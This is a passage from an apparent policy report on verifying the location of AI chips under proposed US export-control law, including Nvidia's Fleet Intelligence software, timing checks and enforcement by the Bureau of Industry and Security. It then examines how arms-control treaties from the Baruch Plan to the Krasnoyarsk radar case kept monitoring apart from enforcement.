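The Act was close to passing in early December 2026 but was not yet law. The House passed its defence bill on 22 July (Ripon Advance, *LaHood's priorities included in House-approved 2027 NDAA*, 2026). By mid-October the Senate Armed Services Committee had its own version, which Cooper and Burke compared with the House bill in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). According to Faisal, House and Senate leaders then agreed to add three chip measures to the final bill, and Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval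 needed on 3 December. As of 4 December the leaders had not yet published the final text, so neither chamber had voted on it, and its wording may differ from the June version. The R Street Institute complained in *The Export Control Cascade Part 2* (2026) that attaching the Act to the defence bill was inhibiting debate about it.

### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

On 30 November 2026, before Congress acted, Nvidia announced that companies outside the United States that rent out its chips would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software. Nvidia had introduced the software in 2025, mainly as a management tool. According to Martin, it shows operators where their GPUs are, monitors the condition of the machines and uses cryptography to check that nobody has tampered with the GPUs. The software is free, and Nvidia has published its source code.

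Customers can use Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence to prove the identity and location of their chips when the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) audits them. Customers receive the data first, and BIS sees it through the audit. Nvidia has not announced whether BIS will get the data at other times, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). A customer that is smuggling chips would therefore see any warning before BIS does, and would have the most reason to hide it.

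Nvidia says the software monitors more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. That is about 0.5% of the 20.2 million advanced AI chips that Epoch AI counts worldwide, a total that includes other manufacturers' chips. The new requirement should raise the number considerably, but Voltgrid News noted that Nvidia had not said when it would start, which chips it would cover, or what would happen to an operator that refused.

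Attestation works only on Nvidia's two newest generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, according to a Tech Times report cited by Voltgrid News. That excludes the H100 and H200, from the generation before Blackwell. Operators can still record where they believe those chips are, but an auditor would have to rely much more on the operators' word.

Nvidia can pressure these operators because they want more chips. Under Commerce Department rules issued in November, companies need a licence to export advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, where the department considers diversion more likely. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at the server company International Computer Concepts, told Martin that his firm would adopt Fleet Intelligence if this helped customers in the region get approval. A buyer who already has enough chips or buys through smugglers has no such reason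 to install it. Nvidia will also keep checking customers' sites after delivery.

### Timing checks against inspections

CSET's study, published in October 2026, is the most thorough comparison of these methods so far. It covers five categories: inspecting chips on site, having owners mail them in, inspecting them by video, tracking them with inventory software, and locating them through satellite signals, network connections or timing. Only on-site inspection and timing checks met all four criteria described earlier. The others all fell short on security, and some were also inaccurate or hard to verify.

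CSET recommends that BIS at first let companies use any method that meets the four criteria. The June text of the Act is more permissive, since it would accept a company's assurance that it can account for its chips. That assurance would often depend on the kind of inventory software that CSET considers not secure enough. CSET estimates that even a timing check is accurate to about 20 miles at best.

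The researchers simulated more than 10 million scenarios and calculated what inspections and timing checks would cost in each one, and how many diverted chips each method should detect. Inspections never detected more diverted chips per dollar than timing checks did, and one likely reason is that they cover fewer chips. Inspectors who visit randomly chosen sites holding 2% of the chips should expect to find about 2% of the diversions. A timing system can check every connected chip every day, and each additional check costs very little once the software and servers are running.

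The result is convincing on cost, but detecting a chip does not recover it. Somebody still has to find out why the chip gave a bad reading, and officials will often need to visit the site. CSET therefore concludes that the most effective system would probably combine timing checks with a small number of inspections.

The study did not estimate how much tracking would deter smugglers. Feldgoise told Tavenner that smugglers would have to spend resources getting around tracking, which would make smuggling more expensive and might deter some of them, but that exactly how much is "unknowable". Even several years of data might not settle the question. If BIS caught more smugglers after tracking began, smuggling could have increased or detection could have improved. If it caught fewer, smugglers might have given up or learned to hide.

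### From an alert to a penalty

Suppose the Act is in force and two hundred chips in the Malaysian data centre stop responding one evening. The operator or exporter notices the missed checks and has a reasonable time to look for a fault. If the chips still don't respond, the company reports them to BIS, assuming the final rule requires it. BIS would probably receive the report days or weeks after the chips left.

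BIS would then compare the alert with information it already has. Tavenner lists its usual sources: trade and licensing data, intelligence, industry tips, companies' admissions and overseas visits known as end-use checks. The alert makes this search much easier because it identifies particular chips and a date. If the operator's explanation is weak, an American official can ask to visit the data centre or, as Avellar and Grunewald propose, require the owner to send in selected chips.

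If the chips are gone, the quickest penalty is to stop supplying the operator. The Commerce Department can refuse it further licences, and Nvidia can decline to sell to it. A prosecution takes longer because the government must prove who moved the chips and what they knew, and a location reading doesn't establish either. Investigators have sometimes gathered stronger evidence by hiding trackers in shipments they already suspected. In 2025, OODA Loop's *US embeds trackers in AI chip shipments to catch diversions to China* relayed this from two people with direct knowledge of the practice, who said the trackers could help build cases against those profiting from illegal exports.

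A Texas case gives some idea of how long a prosecution takes. The Justice Department announced in December 2025 that a company there and its owner had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips between October 2024 and May 2025. They pleaded guilty in October 2025, a year after the scheme began. That is quick for a federal case, but a chip that left in the first month could have been running for most of that year, and the prosecution did not stop it. The scheme was also a small part of the trade. At roughly $30,000 a chip, $160 million would buy about 5,300 chips, so it would take more than 80 such cases to account for 450,000.

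Feldgoise sees the aim of enforcement as finding and breaking up large smuggling rings to reduce future diversion, and he does not expect it to prevent smuggling completely. By that standard, the Texas case was a success, even though many of the chips were already gone.

A much larger case, involving servers worth $2.5 billion, shows how smugglers can deceive inspectors. Insiders at the manufacturer were allegedly part of the scheme. According to Dust Identity (2026), which sells hardware authentication technology, the group kept dummy servers to show Commerce Department inspectors. They used a hair dryer to loosen labels and serial-number stickers, moved these to the dummies, and repacked the dummies in the manufacturer's boxes. Surveillance cameras recorded the swap.

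CSET's judgement that on-site inspection is secure therefore depends on how inspectors identify the machines, and stickers prove very little. The dummies could not have supplied a signature from each chip if the inspectors had switched the servers on and requested one. They would also have failed a timing check, since a box with no working GPU cannot reply to a landmark server. But in either case the smugglers could have claimed that the servers were faulty or still in storage, and the inspectors would have needed to open the boxes.

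Staffing limits how many alerts BIS can follow up. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes the bureau's resources as "extremely constrained". At the failure rate used earlier, 4,500 of a million tracked chips would go silent each year, before counting smuggling or temporary faults. If each case took an official two working days, the bureau would need about 40 full-time staff to investigate them. Companies could resolve most of these cases themselves, but BIS would then depend on their honesty.

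Congress has begun to respond by approving a 23% increase in the bureau's budget for fiscal 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem*. How much this helps will depend on how the bureau spends the money. Timing checks could replace some routine visits and let inspectors concentrate on suspicious sites, but they would also produce many new leads to investigate.

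### Industry's objections

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the Act's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the Act, later told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had privately said the company could meet them. No written record supports his account, which Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) relayed, and Nvidia did not respond to MIT Technology Review's questions about it.

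The engineering evidence favours Foster. AI Frontiers' *Can "Location Verification" Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* argues that the chips already have the communication hardware they need, so Nvidia would only have to issue a firmware update that lets them exchange messages with landmarks. IAPS also found that software-only timing checks seemed feasible and relatively cheap. Nvidia now intends to make location software compulsory for many foreign customers, so it would be hard to argue that the basic task is infeasible. The objection still has some force for older chips and for opponents skilled enough to forge readings, because nobody has shown that the system works on a large scale in either case.

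Security is a more serious worry. Tech Policy Press warned that tracking features could lead to new threats. Any software that answers outside messages gives attackers another target, and a list of valuable chips' locations would be worth stealing. Some critics compare the plan to the Clipper Chip, a 1990s encryption device with a built-in way for the American government to read messages. The CAIS Action Fund replies that a location check doesn't give anyone a key to the owner's data, and that the companies holding the readings would tell the authorities only when they had credible evidence of a problem.

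The answer about encryption is sound, but the assurance about who holds the data fits the June text less well, because that text would let the Commerce Department keep its own record of chips and users and require companies to supply the information. The text also tells the department to prioritize reducing confidentiality and cybersecurity risks when it develops stronger mechanisms, but foreign governments may not find that reassuring. Beijing has already denounced the three measures as a threat to global supply chains (Chow 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

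Critics also expect law-abiding companies to bear most of the burden. Tech Policy Press argued that these companies would spend time and money installing unproven systems and reporting false alarms, while established smuggling networks kept hiding the real users behind resellers and complicated financing. Rudometkin told Martin that the November licensing rules already added another layer of compliance for honest Malaysian customers who had passed every background check, though he was "all for it" if it got products into the right hands.

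AI Frontiers argues that even an imperfect check would give BIS an early sign of suspicious activity and allow it to act faster and more precisely. Supporters do not claim that tracking would stop every smuggler. Under the June text, the Commerce Department could recommend looser export rules for chips with security mechanisms, so honest companies that accepted tracking might be able to sell to more countries.

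If the rules instead drove buyers to foreign competitors, the department could waive them. It would first have to find that the rules unduly burdened American competitiveness, that the mechanisms were inconsistent with national security, and that its existing powers had not dealt with foreign chips that escape the rules. It would also have to give Congress at least 30 days' notice and a detailed quantitative analysis justifying the waiver.

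## Why have arms-control treaties kept monitoring apart from enforcement?

Rival states have rarely agreed to let one authority set the rules for them, collect the evidence and impose the penalties, as the US government does with chip exports. The United States proposed such an authority for nuclear energy in 1946, and the dispute that followed covered many of the issues that divide designers of AI chips today.

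### The Baruch Plan

On 14 June 1946 the American delegate Bernard Baruch presented his government's plan to the UN Atomic Energy Commission. His speech, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), called for an International Atomic Development Authority to own or manage every nuclear activity that could lead to a bomb, and to license and inspect the rest. Once this system was working and governments had agreed on punishments, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of the ones it had.

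Giving the Authority ownership of uranium plants was meant to make inspection easier. If governments could run their own plants, an inspector who found one would have to work out what its owner intended. Making the Authority the only lawful operator would avoid this, because anybody else's plant would be "an unambiguous danger signal".

Baruch also wanted penalties "as immediate and certain in their execution as possible" for any country that illegally possessed a bomb or material for one, seized the Authority's plants, interfered with its work, or ran dangerous projects without a licence. Under the UN Charter, any of the five permanent members of the Security Council could veto sanctions, but Baruch wanted no veto to protect violators, mainly because he thought there would be no time for debate. A country starting from nothing might need several years to build a bomb, but one that seized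 a working plant might need only twelve months, or less if it had prepared in secret. Automatic punishment was Baruch's own addition, and according to the Carnegie Endowment (2005), it went much further than the recommendations of the Acheson-Lilienthal report, the American study that preceded his plan.

The Soviet Union's first objection was to the order of events. Five days after Baruch's speech, its delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that states ban the bomb first and work out the controls afterwards. *The politics of verification*, a Cold War study from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), describes how Americans saw a promise to disarm without controls as an empty gesture, while the Soviet side saw inspection without disarmament as spying.

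In a February 1947 speech, recorded in the UN Security Council's *Hundred and Sixth Meeting* (1947), Gromyko agreed that violators must be punished, with sanctions if necessary. But he insisted that the five permanent members decide on sanctions unanimously, as the Charter required, and complained that dropping the veto would treat the great powers as likely violators from the start. He accepted that the inspecting body might take some decisions by majority. The Soviet Union was therefore prepared, at least in public, to let others outvote it on some inspection decisions but not on sanctions.

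Removing the punishment clause probably would not have saved the plan. Stalin had started a crash programme to build his own bomb in August 1945, and the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* quotes Gromyko saying forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given it up. Cables from Stalin's files show that his foreign minister, Molotov, added international inspection to the Soviet proposal in November 1946, after the Americans had attacked the proposal for lacking it. The commission adopted Baruch's proposals at the end of December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but Moscow could still block them in the Security Council. The plan was a dead letter by early 1947, according to a US government history published by OSTI.

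The episode is therefore weak evidence that automatic punishment alone can wreck an agreement. But it does show why a state in the minority would fear such punishment, since Moscow could infer from the ten-to-nothing vote roughly how a body without a veto would treat it.

### Who gathers evidence and who acts on it

Later agreements mostly followed the division Gromyko had been willing to discuss, which separated inspection from punishment. The table draws on Ifft's account of the treaties and on Baker's in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023).

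| Agreement | Who gathers evidence | Who judges | What can follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), with tips from national intelligence services | The IAEA's Board of Governors, on nuclear safeguards only | The board reports non-compliance to the UN Security Council, which decides whether to act |
| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (not in force) | A worldwide sensor network, and states' own technical means | Member states, individually and through their council and conference | Referral to the United Nations |
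| Chemical Weapons Convention | Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons | The organisation's Executive Council and the conference of member states | The conference takes especially grave cases to the General Assembly and the Security Council |
| US-Soviet and US-Russian arms treaties | Each side's satellites and, under later treaties, its inspectors | Each government, after talks in a joint commission | Each government chooses its own response |

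The test-ban treaty separates data from judgement most carefully. Its network, when complete, will have 337 facilities to detect explosions and sample the air for radioactive particles. A data centre in Vienna sends the results to member states and helps those without their own experts to analyse them. Each state still has to decide for itself what happened. It may also use data from its own satellites or sensors to support a request for an on-site inspection, so no state has to rely on the network alone.

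The IAEA has more authority to judge, since its board can find that a country has broken the agency's safeguards, the rules for accounting for nuclear material. But the Security Council decides on sanctions, and the veto that Baruch wanted to remove still applies there.

Some treaties let their own organisations impose modest penalties. Ifft lists fines, loss of voting rights and expulsion from an executive council. States have evidently been willing to write penalties into a treaty when they are minor, but decisions on larger ones, such as economic sanctions or military action, have stayed with governments and the Security Council.

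Separating monitoring from enforcement has not obviously made detection worse. Baker found no known major failure in the strongest monitoring system in each of three areas: nuclear nonproliferation, US-Soviet arms limits and nuclear test bans. However, there were few known attempts at serious violations to detect, and undiscovered violations would not appear in the record.

### Why governments divided the work

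The most basic difficulty is finding an enforcer that both sides trust. Only another powerful state, or a group of them, can force a powerful state to do anything, and those enforcers will probably include its rivals. International organisations do not fully solve the problem. Chayes (2006), in *Security in an Age of Anxiety*, writes that relying on them to verify compliance has caused distrust, because states question their objectivity and competence. International organisations may also lack the best evidence. Ifft thinks intelligence services will never share everything they know with them, for fear of exposing their sources.

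Victors have sometimes combined inspection with coercion. After the First World War the Allies supervised German disarmament, and after the 1991 Gulf War the Security Council created a commission to find and eliminate Iraq's banned weapons. Both systems applied to countries that had just lost a war, whereas a state negotiating as an equal can refuse such terms.

Strong and weak states alike also dislike giving up the final decision. The United States had championed intrusive inspections in the 1980s, but when it ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997, Senator Jesse Helms insisted on 28 conditions, one of which let the government refuse a surprise inspection on national security grounds. A government that reserves the right to refuse inspections is unlikely to promise to accept sanctions in every case.

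Ambiguous evidence is a more respectable reason for keeping monitoring apart from enforcement, and better sensors cannot always resolve the ambiguity. Ifft describes frequent disputes under the 1963 Limited Test Ban Treaty over the English word "debris" and its Russian counterpart "osadki", which differed slightly in meaning even though both texts were equally valid. Under a treaty on conventional forces in Europe, the parties disagreed about when an armoured vehicle counted as an ambulance.

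Careful drafting can remove some ambiguity, though. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty prohibits a nuclear explosion but not preparations for one, and even clear evidence of preparations does not justify a request for an inspection. The negotiators avoided having to judge intentions, but accepted that a state could legally prepare a test, withdraw from the treaty and carry it out.

Even a clear rule will sometimes produce false alarms. Suppose a treaty covers 200 of a country's sites, and each has a 1% chance of causing a false alarm in a given year. The chance of at least one false alarm that year is about 87%. If sanctions followed automatically, a country that complied with the treaty would be sanctioned almost every year and would soon have little reason to keep complying. If officials first had to ask for an explanation, an exchange of letters would resolve most of these alarms.

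But human judgement doesn't reliably prevent the worst mistakes. Ifft recalls that some people during the Cold War were too ready to take earthquakes for nuclear tests. Before the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American officials treated Iraq's resistance to inspections as evidence of weapons that it no longer had. The UN inspectors' findings were more accurate, as Chayes points out, but the inspectors did not decide whether to go to war. Leaving decisions to people limits the harm from small false alarms, but they may still go to war over a false alarm they want to believe.

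Governments also have to decide how much a proven violation matters. Ifft distinguishes three kinds: technical lapses, such as a late declaration; violations that matter mainly because politicians or the press take them up; and violations that could change a military balance. Treaty law makes a similar distinction by reserving the term "material breach" for repudiating a treaty or violating a provision essential to its purpose. Technical lapses are so common that a fixed penalty would apply to many countries, including the United States. In more serious cases, the priority is usually to get the state to stop, and Ifft suggests it may stop sooner if it does not have to admit guilt. An automatic penalty leaves no room for such a bargain.

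Inspectors depend on the country they inspect to let them in, which is one reason why they report ambiguities and leave accusations to governments. But neutral language helps only if the country believes that its enemies will not get the inspectors' information. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) uses Iraq to show what happens when a country does not believe this. Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996 but continued to obstruct inspectors, mostly at Saddam Hussein's palaces and at the office responsible for his personal security. Inspectors had good reason to investigate that office, because it had also been in charge of hiding the weapons programmes. But the United States was trying to have Saddam overthrown, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup. Although the inspectors'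 formal role was only to gather evidence, they were not separate enough from a government that wanted to remove the regime.

### What monitoring gives away

Coe and Vaynman argue that the same problem has prevented many arms-control agreements. Monitoring has to reveal enough to show that a state is complying, but not so much that its rival learns how to attack or outbuild it. They call this the trade-off between transparency and security, and model it with two states, in which state A monitors state B, and B may secretly try to build a new weapon.

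In each period, trying costs B an amount *k* and succeeds with probability *λ*. If B fails, A detects the attempt with probability *τ*. If B succeeds, A finds out anyway, because B will use its new strength to demand concessions. B therefore loses the benefits of the deal with probability *λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*). If we ignore the lower value of future benefits, A can persuade B to comply when:

[*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)] × *S* ≥ *λ* × *G* − *k*

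*S* is what the two states together save by having a deal, so it is the most A can offer B for complying. *G* is how much better off B is with the weapon than if it is caught and loses the deal.

Suppose *S* is 100, *G* is 600, *k* is 10 and B has a 10% chance of success in each period. The right-hand side is then 50, so B must face at least a 50% chance of losing the deal. That requires A to detect at least 44% of failed attempts. If A's satellites can do this, the states need no inspections. Otherwise, B has to open its territory to inspectors, and A may learn other things, such as where B's air defences are weak. The deal is possible if B can safely allow enough access for a 60% detection rate, but if B can safely allow only enough for 30%, no level of inspection will satisfy both sides.

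If monitoring revealed only whether B was complying, a deal would always be possible in this model, even if A could respond to cheating only slowly. With perfect monitoring, A would know at once that B had started to arm, and would be no worse off than without a deal. This is encouraging for reporting without built-in enforcement, because the model has no enforcer other than A itself. But the result holds only if A keeps the ability to respond that it would have had without the deal. If A let its weapons programme run down because it trusted the agreement, it could end up worse off.

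Coe and Vaynman test the idea on Iraq, the interwar period and the Cold War. In the 1920s and 1930s the great powers agreed to limit large warships, which took years to build in shipyards that spies could easily watch. They did not agree to limit aircraft or armies, because civilian aircraft factories could switch to military production and only inspectors could have kept track of this. Britain opposed such inspections partly because they could have revealed that its stocks of war material were dangerously low, which would have given France reason to doubt Britain's promise to defend it against Germany.

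In the 1980s the United States proposed inspections at any time and in any place to enforce a ban on intermediate-range missiles, but then realised that it could not accept Soviet inspectors in its own factories on those terms. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty instead relied on more limited inspections. American officials devised a sensor for a missile factory that showed whether each departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the technical details of permitted ones. The Soviet leadership had concluded that its generals were hiding their own incompetence more than any real secrets.

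Governments can exaggerate these fears. SIPRI's study gives several examples of states demanding inspections that they expected the other side to refuse. President Nixon told his negotiators to insist on on-site inspection if the Soviet Union proposed banning missiles with several independently aimed warheads, and his chief negotiator thought Nixon must have known the demand stood little chance. Coe and Vaynman's case is strongest where they can cite private documents, such as the cabinet papers in which British ministers worried about their empty stores, because these were not written to impress the public.

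The trade-off also helps to explain why states prefer a monitor that cannot punish them. In 1955 President Eisenhower proposed "Open Skies", under which American and Soviet aircraft would photograph each other's territory to guard against surprise attack. According to SIPRI's study, the United States already had the weapons for a strike on Soviet nuclear forces but lacked accurate targeting information, which the photographs would have supplied. Information is most dangerous when whoever holds it can act on it by force. A neutral organisation that reported only whether a state was complying could in principle avoid the problem, if both sides trusted it to report cheating and keep out spies.

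### Why better monitoring may not make an AI agreement easier

The INF sensor eased this trade-off, but technical progress may not do the same with AI. Mark Daley, chief AI officer at Western University in Canada, argues in *Proving the Negative* (2026) that with AI, improving one part of verification can make another part worse.

His example is an agreement in which the United States and China each declare in advance any training run above a certain size. Chips would supply records of their use, and a joint secretariat would check them. Each record might reveal very little, but a long series could show how often a laboratory runs experiments, when its chips fail and how quickly the country could mobilise its computing power. AI tools that help the secretariat find an undeclared run would also help an intelligence service draw these conclusions, and better tools might extract more from the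 stored records years later. A state may therefore supply less data.

Less data leaves more doubt about compliance, and opponents of the agreement can use that doubt to demand stricter monitoring, which revives the fear of spying. Daley compares this to the negotiations over a nuclear test ban in early 1963, when the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. Those figures reflected how much uncertainty each government would accept, not a seismologist's calculation. The treaty signed that year did not cover underground tests, which were the ones that needed inspections.

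No government has yet tried an AI agreement of this kind, so Daley's argument relies on nuclear history and on reasoning about what data could reveal. It shows that better monitoring can reduce the chance of agreement, not that it usually will. Daley proposes a remedy he calls filterability, which resembles the INF sensor. Designers would separate the answer about compliance from all other information, and the inspected state could check what the monitors had collected and kept. Researchers have measured and reduced leaks of other information in six limited verification tasks, but Daley calls it conjecture that the approach would work for a whole system facing a hostile state.

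### Is monitoring worth much without a settled response?

Christopher Ford, a former US arms-control official, said in a 2021 speech, *Some Thoughts on Modern Arms Control Challenges*, that there is little point in good verification, or even in a treaty, if a state is not willing to act on a violation. He added that even minor violations can form a pattern serious enough to make a country reconsider an agreement. The strategist Fred Iklé had already asked in 1961 what should follow detection.

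This is an argument against passive governments more than against separating monitoring from enforcement. Ford himself observes that treaties do not usually specify how parties will respond to a violation, because a material breach tends to release the other party from its obligations, and the agreement will probably collapse unless the violator corrects the breach. A state can be determined to respond without writing down how. Daley would have the parties agree on graduated consequences in advance, beginning with extra inspections or the loss of market access. He reasons that a system gives no useful warning if it discovers a forbidden training run only after somebody has copied the finished model.

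Chayes, a senior US Air Force official in the Carter administration, argues that monitoring should reassure states that comply as well as deter states that might cheat. In her view, nuclear arsenals did far more than verification to deter the superpowers, yet arms-control agreements were still useful and the two sides seldom violated them. Reassurance requires reliable detection but not a fixed punishment. If each side can see that the other is keeping to a limit, neither has to build weapons as insurance. Ifft similarly points out that inspectors can help preserve an agreement when they find no evidence for an accusation.

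This reply works well for states that want an agreement to last. It does little to answer Ford when a state has already decided to cheat, and Chayes herself doubted that sanctions would deter a leadership determined to build nuclear weapons. The other parties can learn from monitoring which kind of state they are dealing with, but they still need a response that they are able and willing to carry out.

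### Which reasons apply to chips

The lack of a trusted enforcer matters as much for chips as it did for uranium. Whoever issued expiring licences could shut down a rival's data centres, and if several governments shared that power, they would have to settle the argument Baruch and Gromyko had about the veto. If renewing a licence required unanimous agreement, any one government could stop everybody else's chips. A violator could also protect itself if unanimity were needed to withhold a licence. A majority vote avoids both problems, but a state that expects to be outvoted will object as Moscow did.

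States may resist automatic blocking by chips less than they resisted automatic punishment. Baruch wanted to punish a whole country for breaking the rules, whereas a chip that blocks an oversized training run only prevents what the country had promised not to do. Nuclear arms control had no close equivalent, although governments did consider physical controls. Under Baruch's plan, the Authority would have run the dangerous plants itself. His speech also mentioned "denatured" nuclear material, treated to make it harder to use in a bomb, though he thought the public overestimated the protection it gave. A form of physical control was therefore on offer in 1946, and the Soviet Union rejected it along with the rest of the plan, so a lack of suitable technology cannot fully explain why states kept enforcement separate from monitoring.

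Chips also change the consequences of a false alarm. An owner whose chip stops by mistake loses computing time, which is much less serious than sanctions or an invasion, and somebody can usually switch the chip back on. But a faulty rule could stop every chip of one model on the same day, while inspectors tend to make mistakes one site at a time.

Like the test ban, a limit on the amount of computing avoids the question of intent. Officials would still have to decide what it meant when chips failed to report and whether a small excess mattered. Baker expects that inspectors would also have to visit to check whether the monitoring features are present and intact. Those inspectors would depend on the host country's consent, as nuclear inspectors do.

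Baker is fairly optimistic about secrecy. Nearly all states have disclosed where their nuclear energy facilities are, and the superpowers even told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were, so states should be able to tolerate disclosing the locations of data centres. He thinks the main difficulties could be reduced to a level that governments have managed before if researchers first develop secure ways to inspect chips without exposing the owner's data and states start with a limited system that they can expand.

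That preparation is harder for AI chips than for missiles. The INF sensor could work because banned and permitted missiles differed physically. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, a 2025 review, reports Hickey's argument that future verification will similarly depend on making permitted and restricted AI systems easier to tell apart. But permitted and forbidden computations can run on identical chips, so a monitor has to learn something about the computation itself, which contains the owner's secrets.

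The superpowers could also tolerate a modest amount of cheating because, as Chayes notes, both had so many weapons that a slight imbalance could not threaten either side's security. Cheating on an AI agreement may be harder to tolerate. Daley warns that if a large enough lead gave one country a lasting advantage, that country would have little reason to accept monitoring. Its rivals could still respond to a violation by leaving the agreement and resuming their own development, but by then they might be unable to catch up.

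## What happened when treaty monitors found violations?

Fred Iklé, who later ran the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, published "After Detection—What?" in *Foreign Affairs* in January 1961. Negotiators were then arguing about how to catch secret nuclear tests, and Iklé thought they were neglecting the harder problem of how to respond to violations. A government tempted to cheat considers what its rivals will do if they find out. If it expects to discourage, evade or withstand their response, even near-certain detection will not deter it.

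In *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, a RAND memorandum, Iklé (1960) listed four possible consequences of a detected violation: a reaction by world opinion, a political reaction by the injured country, military measures to restore the situation that would have existed without the agreement, and measures that go further. He expected little from world opinion, partly because people soon forget. He thought sanctions would affect cautious violators more than bold ones, and would probably fail without military backing.

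Restoring the old situation is a weak deterrent too. If a state secretly tests a new warhead and isn't caught, it gains a lead. If it is caught and its rival resumes testing, it is roughly where it would have been without a treaty. Iklé called this "heads you lose, tails we're even". Aarne and Petrie expect the response to a violation of a chip treaty to include withdrawal, which also restores the old situation. To deter a determined cheat, the injured country has to leave it worse off than if it had never signed, for example by starting a military build-up that the cheat cannot match. Iklé described this as a "double sacrifice" because the injured country has to spend more on defence and also risk a faster arms race.

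Democracies have several reasons to avoid the sacrifice that punishing a violation requires. The government may value its other plans involving the violator more than punishing something already done. Voters have to find the evidence authoritative and impartial, which is difficult when much of it is secret. Some voters will oppose any military response because it could lead to nuclear war. International organisations can help keep up pressure on the violator, but the violator can exploit their weaknesses.

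Forty years later, Roberts (2001) asked in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"* whether this pessimism was still justified. The United States had by then joined more than 30 arms-control agreements, many of which had special bodies for handling complaints. Roberts concluded that the context had changed fundamentally but the problem had hardly changed. He found few examples of anyone restoring compliance except where the violator's regime had changed.

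Responding to violations had in some ways become harder. Cheating on a treaty with many members may threaten only a few of them, and Roberts noted that Middle Eastern states had shown little interest in North Korea's violations, and East Asian states little in Iraq's. Restorative measures were not always available. The United States had given up biological weapons in 1969 and would not rebuild its arsenal because Russia had cheated. Allies had grown suspicious of American evidence, especially after Washington failed to convince them in the 1980s that the Soviet Union and its proxies were using chemical and biological weapons in Asia. Roberts added that some governments must find it more convenient to dispute the evidence than to act on it.

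### Five violations and their delays

The table gives the dates for five of the best-known cases. The delays run from the first detection, so they exclude any time the violation was hidden. For Russia, the delay starts when American officials first raised the matter with Moscow, because the United States has not published the date its intelligence agencies reached their conclusion.

| Violation | First detected | Formal finding | First penalty | Did behaviour change? |
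|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk | July 1983 | February 1985 (1 year 7 months) | May 1986 (2 years 10 months) | Yes, in September 1989 |
| North Korea's undeclared plutonium | September 1992 | April 1993 (7 months) | UN sanctions, October 2006 (14 years 1 month) | Partly, from 1994 to 2002 |
| Iran's undeclared nuclear work | August 2002 | September 2005 (3 years 1 month) | UN sanctions, December 2006 (4 years 4 months) | Not in response to the first sanctions |
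| Russia's banned cruise missile | By May 2013 | July 2014 (1 year 2 months) | US export restrictions, December 2017 (4 years 7 months) | No |
| Iraq's false weapons declarations | June 1991 | July 1991 (1 month) | Sanctions already in force | Largely, but in secret |

Excluding Iraq, the shortest wait for a penalty was almost three years. Formal findings came sooner in every case, though the people making them sometimes held back for political reasons. The IAEA works to deadlines for detecting a diversion of nuclear material, but the Security Council has no deadline for responding to one.

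### The radar at Krasnoyarsk

The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty barred the United States and the Soviet Union from defending their whole territory against ballistic missiles. Such a defence would need very large radars, which took five to seven years to build and were too big to hide. The negotiators therefore allowed early-warning radars only on each country's periphery, facing outward. If one country started building a radar elsewhere, the other would have years of warning before it was finished.

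In July 1983 American intelligence found a large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, more than 700 km from the nearest border and facing north-east across Soviet territory. Koch, Scheber and Guthe (2018) report in *Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements* that work had probably begun a year or two earlier. Although one of the buildings eventually stood about 80 metres tall, analysts missed the site at first because they had seen no reason to search that region closely.

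Most former Soviet officials say that they built the radar at Krasnoyarsk to close a gap in their early-warning network. A legal site at Norilsk, in the far north, would have cost more because it meant building on permafrost. By their account, the Soviet government knew that the Krasnoyarsk site would break the treaty and expected the Americans to find the radar quickly, but thought Washington would treat it as a technical violation. If that account is right, the case closely fits Iklé's argument, because the Soviet government expected detection and went ahead anyway.

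President Reagan told Congress in January 1984 that the radar was "almost certainly" a violation, and dropped the qualification in February 1985. Moscow at first claimed the radar was for tracking satellites, although it pointed towards the horizon and could not detect objects overhead. Soviet leaders later offered to stop work if the Americans stopped modernising radars in Greenland and Britain, then to remove the equipment in return for an American promise to stay in the treaty, and finally to turn the site into an international space centre. Washington rejected each offer and insisted that the Soviets dismantle the radar.

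The United States was much less firm about penalties. In May 1986 Reagan stopped observing the limits of SALT II, an unratified treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, but he was responding to Soviet violations in general. In March 1987 his administration called past compliance an essential condition for future agreements, but nine months later it signed the INF Treaty on intermediate-range missiles while the radar was still standing. The Defense Department wanted to declare a material breach, but the State Department objected and the White House never declared one.

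In September 1989 Mikhail Gorbachev agreed to dismantle the Krasnoyarsk radar without conditions, and his foreign minister publicly admitted the violation a month later. Koch and colleagues give most of the credit to American persistence and the rest to Gorbachev, who wanted better relations with the West and more control over his generals. One could just as easily give Gorbachev most of the credit, since American persistence had achieved little with his predecessors or during his first four years in office.

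The United States could wait because the violation was slow. A radar begun in 1981 or 1982 would not have been finished until between 1986 and 1989, and it could not have defended the country on its own. A response that took six years still came soon enough to keep the Soviet Union from gaining much.

### North Korea and Iran

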